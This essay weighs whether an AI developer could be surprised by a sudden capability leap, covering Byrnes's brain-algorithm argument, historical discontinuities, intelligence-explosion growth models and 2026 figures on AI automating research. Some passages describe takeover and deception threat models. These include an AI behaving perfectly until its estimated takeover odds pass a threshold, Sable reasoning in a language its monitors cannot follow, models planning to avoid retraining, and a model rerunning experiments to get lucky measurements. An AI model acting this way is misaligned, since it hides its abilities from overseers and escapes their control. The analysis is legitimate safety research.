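Another defender, commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, argues that Sable's three new features are no stranger than what separates GPT-5 from GPT-4. GPT-5 can use tools such as web search and run programs. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and gave it a private scratchpad for its reasoning. Much of its training data came from other AI systems. The commenter guesses that these advances first worked together in one large run that went on for weeks with little supervision. The comparison makes Sable more believable, but it treats more than two years of development and several intermediate models as one step. The commenter concedes that reality will probably be somewhat more continuous and places the story at about the 80th percentile of weirdness, given current trends.

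They also argued about how much of Sable's behaviour is new. Collier said that Sable is the first model in the story that can deliberately change itself during training to reason better. The defender replied that earlier models in the book had thought about how to avoid retraining, so only Sable's success is new. After rereading the passage, Collier agreed that Galvanic's engineers had built Sable to reason in vectors. But she noted that during the night its thoughts turn into something like a new language, which nobody planned and the monitoring systems can't follow. Another commenter, broadly on the book's side, granted that this is a sudden jump in ability that breaks the company's oversight, and that a story with more continuous progress might not have had one.

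MIRI's other reply is that none of this matters very much. Bensinger compares a developer to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but at some point the general can win, and earlier tests of his loyalty may not reveal what he will do then. A commenter in the discussion of Barak's post gave a similar example, in which an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day and the AI will act only once the estimate passes 22%. It behaves perfectly until day 23, when its behaviour changes abruptly even though its ability has grown smoothly.

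Barak thinks this treats AI too much as a single agent with a single goal. If many copies from many companies were making that calculation, some would misjudge it and get caught. He doesn't assume that people would respond well, and can imagine companies explaining away a series of growing failures until it is too late, but he would call that missing many chances. Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agrees that a long period with weaker systems would be valuable, and says only that practice on easier problems isn't the same as a second attempt at the hard one.

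The soldier argument may well be right about the danger of powerful AI in general, but it supports the accident scenario much less. The ruler knows how many soldiers the general has, and misjudges either the general's loyalty or how many soldiers a coup requires. Galvanic misjudges the size of the army, which stands for how powerful its AI is. For a developer to make that mistake after one night, the night has to achieve far more than 3% extra computation normally would. In the book, the new parallel scaling method makes this possible. Harms compares the method to the inventions of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and step-by-step reasoning.

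## Whether a new kind of algorithm could produce the leap

Sable's overnight leap depends on an invention, the parallel scaling method. In an older version of the scenario, an invention accounts for nearly all of the leap. A small team finds a much better way for machines to learn, and its system goes from useless to superhuman with a modest amount of computing power. The team would get little warning from experience with existing models, because its system would not be a larger version of any of them.

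### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a series of blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists who receive a proposal from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

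The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. The team was far ahead of everyone else and used its own tools to improve its tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need a few key insights and "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

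Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Leaks have the opposite effect because they let rivals copy the leader. He thought leaks were the main reason no single group had captured all the gains from farming or industry.

Yudkowsky's main answer was that an AI able to redesign itself would be unlike any set of tools. He also wrote that a few minor genetic quirks of brain design can evidently produce an Albert Einstein, though all the self-help books of the twentieth century can't turn an arbitrary person into one. If small changes to a mind's design matter that much, one good idea might improve AI more than one good idea would improve word processors.

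### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, defends the small-team scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks the leap requires something other than large language models, but doesn't require AI to improve itself. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him about large language models.

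Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random settings. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories, and none has led to a practically useful simulation. But some such algorithm must exist, because human brains already run one. Byrnes argues that it can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. With this one brain design, which evolved on the African savannah, people went on to invent farming, science and rockets. They can also learn new skills without anyone redesigning their brains. For example, a person who tries an unfamiliar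 remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours.

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitation. If people tend to write X in context Y, a model trained on their writing will produce X in context Y. This gives the model many abilities quickly, but he thinks they run out near the edge of what people already know. Humans can go further without a teacher. Children who grow up without hearing or seeing any grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doesn't believe that a language model trained on text without grammar would do the same.

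He then guesses that a single gaming GPU could run an AI that uses the brain's method, with human ability and at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He thinks the training would take less than a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so this would be under 2 × 10^22. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford such a run.

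The last step of the argument is that there would be little warning. A system that doesn't imitate people has to work its way up to human understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before anyone is impressed. Language models have made this stage longer, because a new method will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do something they can't. Once it can, he expects superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast based on language models, puts the research needed over the same gap at millions of person-years.

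Byrnes expects this to take at most two years of calendar time, and possibly none, because a single training run could produce both the first system that impresses anyone and the first superintelligence. The developers might still be experimenting, with no product and hardly any internal use. Their tests could also mislead them, because a system that never stops learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

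### What Byrnes made of better coding agents

Byrnes returned to the subject in early 2026, in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira, a software engineer, had just started using AI coding agents seriously and said he hardly looked at his own code any more. He asked whether language models had come further than Byrnes expected. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but he supposed they had come further than he would have guessed if forced to. He hadn't installed the coding agents himself and was relying on what other people told him.

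He also no longer says that language models will plateau. He thinks the term was never right, since chess programs haven't plateaued either and still get better at chess. He now claims that, in some respects, language models will never be as powerful as a human brain.

The most important is building new ideas on other new ideas. A language model keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, which don't change while it works. Whatever it discovers during a task exists only in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once. Byrnes allows that a model might come up with an important new mathematical concept, but he doubts that it could then play with the concept for months and build a field on it. He doesn't think that millions of language models would develop science and technology as humans did, even if they spent thousands of years in a sealed virtual world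 with no new training data. He also warns against generalising from programming, because AI companies have put so much specific effort and specialised data into it.

Shapira suggested that a company could patch the problem by having a model take notes on its work and retraining it every few days. Byrnes doesn't think language models can keep absorbing good new knowledge indefinitely this way. But he said that if somebody found a way, the models would become more ruthless and alien than the developers expected. This may be the version of his argument most relevant to the accident scenario. The accident could happen at an established company, not just in a basement laboratory, if the company adds a new way of learning to what it thinks is its next ordinary model.

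The change from "plateau" to "some respects" makes his position harder to test, since he can attribute almost any success to similarity with the training data. He said that language models struggle more the further they get from anything humans have done. Yet he counts new Mathematical Olympiad problems as similar to the tens of thousands already published, so it is hard to say in advance what would be far enough away. His narrower claim, about accumulating knowledge over months and years, is easier to test. It would be disproved if a language model spent a year developing a new field without being retrained.

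### Whether weaker versions would come first

In a 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the speed of AI progress, Paul Christiano argued that powerful technologies nearly always have weaker predecessors that people notice and pay for. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants, and so on". He thinks the timing of a technology's first version matters, and that people usually build it somewhat before it would be a very big deal and then improve it gradually.

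Christiano thought heavy investment would make a leap less likely. He said DeepMind could make such a large advance in Go because a big laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. But he expected that by the time AI became really powerful, the industry would have spent so much that few easy improvements would be left, and it would be hard for anyone to get far ahead.

Yudkowsky answered that a predecessor can have nearly all the ideas but almost none of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, but they have nothing like 10% of humanity's impact on the world. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His clearest example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny design change can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. The outcome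 depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. After 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while an average of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times larger.

So far, coding has gone the way Christiano described. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's programming model Codex had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, while Christiano thought it was still not useful. Getting from Codex to the agents that impressed Shapira took more than four years of improvements. But this is only one technology, and it uses the kind of methods that Byrnes expects to be replaced. Yudkowsky also said in the exchange that it is easier to build general AI on purpose than by accident. A team that discovered the brain's method would probably have been looking for it, and would be surprised mainly by how soon and how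 well it worked.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* applied Christiano's argument to brain-like AI. The first version would be inefficient, so people would run it in the huge data centres that already exist for language models, and probably combine it with those models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. The first powerful system would therefore appear at a rich, closely watched company. This makes it unlikely that someone would build it by accident in a basement, but a company still could. If the new method was much more efficient than its developers realised, their first full-sized run would produce a far more powerful system than they intended.

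The same commenter looked at how quickly AI passed through the human range in Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from a rating of 2400, around the level of the thousandth-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best. Under the rating formula that Go shares with chess, the later version would score 99.99% against the earlier one. A single run can therefore take a system from strong amateur or professional level to superhuman in about a day.

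Go programs as a group, however, took many years to cover the range of human skill. The commenter also expects general ability to improve less with added computation than Go skill did. In Go, ten times the computation seems to have added two to four standard deviations of human skill, so a system might go from skilled to strongly superhuman with 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, the commenter expects a tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations. The same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would then take nearly 40,000 times as much computation, which no developer would use by mistake.

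Byrnes agrees that the new method will work badly before it works well, but he doesn't think anyone will find the bad version impressive. All of the useful warning could therefore come within those last 0 to 30 person-years. He also doubts that adding imitation would help. Someone who hears a remark they don't understand asks what it means, and he thinks a reflex to repeat it would interfere with learning.

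The disagreement depends partly on how many separate discoveries the brain's method contains. Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain probably combines many innovations. If there were twenty, a team that had found a few might get an AI that was very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest would still take a lot of work. Someone else replied that copying a design isn't like evolving it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who study the brain could be in either position, and they wouldn't know which until their AI worked.

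### Whether the brain has a better method to find

Some critics doubt that there is a hidden method. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* noted that several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it but don't do substantially better. The commenter inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. This is reasonable evidence that rearranging the parts of a language model won't produce a leap. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument, because these networks all learn to predict text by gradient descent, which might be the source of any shared limit. Design has also mattered before. Byrnes cites data from Kaplan and colleagues showing that transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM, improved with scale at different rates.

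The same commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, the brain does prove that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but developers may already have it.

The small genome doesn't settle much either, because it limits only how long the instructions for a brain can be, and short instructions can take a long time to discover. A commenter thought a thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet those models took many years of research. AI Impacts raises a different problem with the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, so it may have skipped many useful intermediate minds that a company would have built. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them share inventions,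 rather than to much better individual brains.

One of the comments helps show what a small team could afford. It estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 operations, and that this much computation cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and will likely cost about $30,000 within five years. This implies that a brain does around 3 × 10^14 operations a second over thirty years, which is almost a billion seconds. Nobody knows the brain's true rate to within a factor of ten. Byrnes's guess for the computation needed for training is at least fifteen times lower than the comment's estimate, which would cost about $13,000 or less at 2025 prices.

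If these numbers are roughly right, a small group that knew the algorithm could afford the chips to run it, and many groups can now run experiments at this scale. But having enough computation doesn't mean that anyone will find the algorithm. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the result was not general AI. Another commenter asked why the comparison should leave out the computation that went into evolving the brain a person is born with. The commenter who made the estimate gave it some weight, but not much, and put the chance of general AI within ten years at about 20% if progress on language models stalled.

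### How often technologies jump

If the details of brains and algorithms can't settle the matter, it may help to ask how often technology of any kind has leapt ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to find out. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came, given the earlier rate of progress. Suppose a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

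They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and fifteen contained one of at least a hundred. Many of these jumps were in trends so irregular that a jump meant little. The researchers then kept only the jumps of at least a century that clearly broke with the past, which left ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
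|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
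| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The figures depend on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing at a steady or exponential rate. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and by that trend it was only 11 or 13 years early. People who disagree about the shape of the AI trend could disagree just as widely about whether a new model was a leap.

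Nuclear weapons are the example of a sudden leap that people worried about AI mention most readily. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, though they did not clearly make explosive power any cheaper. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) suggests several reasons for the jump. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in roughly today's money. Also, by the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale. Byrnes expects a similarly late discovery in AI, but without the enormous project.

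Transatlantic flight is a closer match for his argument. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A new learning method could likewise improve for years while language models remained better at everything people cared about, then overtake them by a wide margin. However, anyone following the progress of aeroplanes could have seen the 1919 record coming, and someone who followed the new method instead of the AI industry's usual tests might also see the leap coming.

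The chance of a leap looks very different depending on whether one counts how often leaps happen or how much progress they account for. Grace found that a trend had a clear jump of at least a century's worth of progress about once in a thousand years, which would give roughly a 1% chance over a decade. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the trends. The second figure is more relevant to someone who is sure that AI will eventually reach superintelligence and wants to know whether it will get there in a leap.

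Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this by looking at 50 technologies chosen more or less at random. Between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%) showed a big discontinuity, by a looser standard than the one used to identify the ten events.

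Most of the jumps AI Impacts found were in features that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its job, and none of them had a jump equal to a century of progress at the previous rate. AI companies spend most of their effort on making models more useful, which suggests smoother progress. The two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, had no jump of even ten years.

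The study's ten-year threshold for a discontinuity makes this less reassuring, because AI can advance a great deal in ten years. Developers went from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. If one training run had produced that entire improvement, AI Impacts would have recorded a jump of about five years, too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A leap of that size could easily be enough to produce an AI far more powerful than intended, and the study doesn't show how common such leaps are.

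## Whether AI doing AI research could produce the leap

In Byrnes's scenario, people discover the method that produces the leap. AI models now do a growing share of AI research, so they could also discover it. If each model helps build a better one, which then helps more with the next, progress might speed up until one of the steps surprises the developer.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, described this loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord retells a numerical version that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, published in 1985. In it, AI takes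 over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the speed would become infinite.

The current version of the idea, described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), starts with the models companies already have rather than a machine that surpasses everyone. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As models get better at research, they add to the effective number of researchers, who then produce better models. The paper focuses on software (training methods, data and code). A company can use a software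 improvement almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to reach its data centres.

### When the loop would be a surprise

No company is likely to start this loop by accident, because the industry openly aims to automate AI research. In a 2026 statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, staff of the major Western AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to doing so. The staff asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. More than 1,350 people signed the statement, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

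A company might deliberately hand its research to AI but underestimate the speedup, expecting to move twice as fast and instead moving ten times as fast. Or it might treat a new model as a better coding assistant when the model can already run a research programme. The model could also start improving itself without being asked, as in AI in Context's retelling of the Sable story, where Sable retrains itself.

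### A simple growth model

Whether the loop speeds up or runs down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of the software and C the total research effort that has gone into it, and suppose that

A = C^r

Here r is the number of times the software's quality, A, doubles when total effort, C, doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good supplies effort twice as fast, so that C grows at the rate A. Doubling A requires multiplying C by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The AI researchers supply that effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

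If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first five doublings | When growth becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 59 months | Never |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 24 months | About 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 17 months | About 20 months |

If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. Computers have physical limits, and r must eventually fall below 1. The last column therefore only gives a date by which the equation must have stopped working.

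The early doublings are fairly slow even at r = 2, where the first three take 6, 4.2 and 3 months. A developer measuring its software's progress would have more than a year to notice the acceleration before it became extreme.

### Estimates of r and of the size of an explosion

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values too low for an intelligence explosion.

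To find out how fast progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general equation,

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds things up, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If E grows in proportion to A, each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to halve the computation needed to train a model of given ability. After about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast, and AI would improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year.

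This result depends on a surprisingly high value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord gives λ as at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and are hard to coordinate. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. With λ = 1 and the same β, r would be 0.99 and progress wouldn't accelerate. Changing λ without changing β isn't quite fair, because both come from the same data, but the calculation shows that a small change in λ is enough to remove the explosion.

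In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research nonprofit Forethought estimated the likely size of the explosion. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that AI, once it can do all AI research, would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be very disruptive, but the developer would probably still see several models along the way.

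Another Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), argues that the growth of AI labour makes rapid progress likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and the paper estimates that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster. In its breakdown of recent progress, each year the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5, better algorithms have added a factor of about 3, and improvements made after pretraining perhaps another 3. The last two are software, and counted in doublings they account for about three-fifths of the total. AI doing AI research would therefore speed up the larger part of progress, while the rest would still depend on how fast companies could build data centres.

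Ord raises a more basic problem with the estimates. In many of these models A measures efficiency, so a higher A means that a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. This "labour explosion", as he calls it, could leave a developer with a hundred times as many AI workers, none of them much cleverer than before. That would be dangerous, but the developer would know how many copies it was running. The accident scenario requires the gains to make an individual model more capable. Ord thinks AI would presumably pursue both kinds of improvement, but that no one has yet properly modelled gains in individual capability.

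### Limits on compute, data and experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, each doing a day's work every day. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

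These researchers would have to share the company's chips. If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI researchers without buying more hardware, each would have a ten-thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The AI researchers would also run on these chips, which would leave fewer for training.

How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are informative. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in which a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs equally. But researchers can sometimes test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to larger ones, as they do with scaling laws. Nobody has enough data to say how far small experiments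 can replace large ones.

The experiments that use the least compute are the most likely to leave a developer surprised by a large model, because they predict its loss better than its abilities, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. A company whose AI researchers found many improvements through such experiments might know that its next model would be much better, but not which abilities would improve.

The gains could be uneven because useful data is easier to generate in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues note that models can practise mathematics and programming on problems that a computer checks, and that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software. Biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory work. The loop might therefore produce a model that is far ahead in AI research and hacking, while its knowledge of viruses improves at closer to the usual rate.

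### What companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on AI's share of the work. By May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, with their likely output without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much with the model, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

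The effect on overall progress was much smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview again reports a roughly fourfold productivity gain, based on a survey of technical staff, but estimates that the company was progressing less than twice as fast as it would without AI. Promising ideas still need computing power to test at scale. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace, one of its thresholds for dangerous ability in AI research, would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold productivity gain would make progress only about 30% faster.

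Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 implies that doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Anthropic's figures imply a gain of about 14%. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, because Chan and colleagues' comes from years when companies were adding chips as well as researchers, while Anthropic's is about what extra labour can do with the chips a company already has. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the added chips may make their estimates of r too high. A loop that runs faster than anyone can build data centres would be closer to Anthropic's situation, though Anthropic's estimate is rough and concerns AI that helps people rather than replacing them.

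Some outsiders doubted even the fourfold figure. In the title of a post on the 80,000 Hours reading list, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff that productive.

In the first weeks, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. The company followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that sometimes the model had only carried out a person's plan reliably. While optimising one program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic's measure of overall ability had risen faster than usual, but after interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

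On narrower tasks, AI was already far ahead of people. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer well to full-sized models.

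Choosing what to work on remained the main human advantage, but it was shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. A model from November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Because the person had chosen badly in every case, the results are stronger evidence that the models improved than that they have better judgement than people. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision by August, up from 1% in March.

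Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October, its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), said the company was progressing at its usual steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI. AI was writing most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The model had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it for the faster release schedule, with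 four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but did not claim that the process runs by itself.

Both statements could be true. AI might help a company finish and release models sooner without making its best models improve faster. It might also keep progress steady as ideas get harder to find. The October statement is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend.

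### Whether one model generation would be enough

Ord points out that the loop moves in steps, which limits how explosive it can be. If every generation of AI takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by any particular date. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though companies can also improve a model between runs.

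Running their equation in three-month steps shows how much this matters. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, progress starts at today's pace, and the AI researchers improve only when the company finishes a new model. The table compares each model's software efficiency with the previous model's.

| New model | Time since the start | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
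| First | 3 months | 1.5 times |
| Fourth | 12 months | 1.8 times |
| Eighth | 24 months | 3.5 times |
| Eleventh | 33 months | 18 times |
| Twelfth | 36 months | 54 times |

Without the steps, growth would have become infinite after nineteen months, but with them the gains take two years to become striking. A developer who expected each model to repeat the last one's gain would be only slightly wrong in the first year but wrong by a factor of three at the twelfth model. By then the software would be 11 million times as efficient as at the start, though diminishing returns might well have set in long before. A developer who recorded the gains would see them growing and could predict the next one fairly well.

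The loop by itself is a poor explanation for a leap like Sable's, because it speeds up over many generations and the developer has a chance to notice at each one.

A surprise is more likely in the first model built after a company hands its research over to AI. The calculation above assumes that full automation leaves the pace of progress unchanged at first, but automation could raise it immediately. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, a 10,000-fold increase, would make progress nearly six times as fast, even with the low exponent that Anthropic's figures imply. In three months the software would become about fourteen times as efficient, compared with 1.6 times at today's pace. This extrapolates Anthropic's estimate far beyond the gains it was based on, and the AI researchers would have to be as good as the people they replaced. But the increase is large enough to matter and would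 happen within one generation.

A gradual handover would spread the increase over several models. The rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic took about five months, which is fast but visible to anyone keeping track. The increase would be more sudden if a company waited to use AI for independent research until one model was good enough, then gave the work to millions of copies of it.

Measuring the pace of progress might not give enough warning. As Anthropic noted about Mythos Preview, the trend up to a new model reflects help from earlier models, and the new model's own contribution appears only in its successors. If a model is a much better researcher than its testers realise, the first clear sign in the trend may be the next model, which is the one that could be dangerous. To catch the change earlier, the company would have to look at the work the AI does from week to week.

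The growth equation also leaves out single large discoveries, because it treats progress as the sum of many small ones. Millions of AIs doing research might find the kind of learning method that Byrnes thinks people have missed, although he doubts that language models could do such original work. That method could produce a far larger gain than anything in the earlier trend. If the AIs had also planned the training run, few people at the company might understand why the new model was different.

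AI researchers are divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues report that specialists at a workshop couldn't agree on whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off. They warn that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

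## How developers could fail to notice

A leap in capability becomes an accident only if the developer learns of it too late. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, monitoring its training and using it, and each of these methods can make the model look weaker than it is.

METR's measurements allow a rough comparison of the errors. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete quadruples each year, as Barak says, it doubles every six months. A test that underestimates this length by a factor of two therefore hides six months of ordinary progress, and one that underestimates it by a factor of ten hides about twenty months.

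### Weak elicitation and faulty tests

In one of Anthropic's research tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold one with forty hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. The same model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold.

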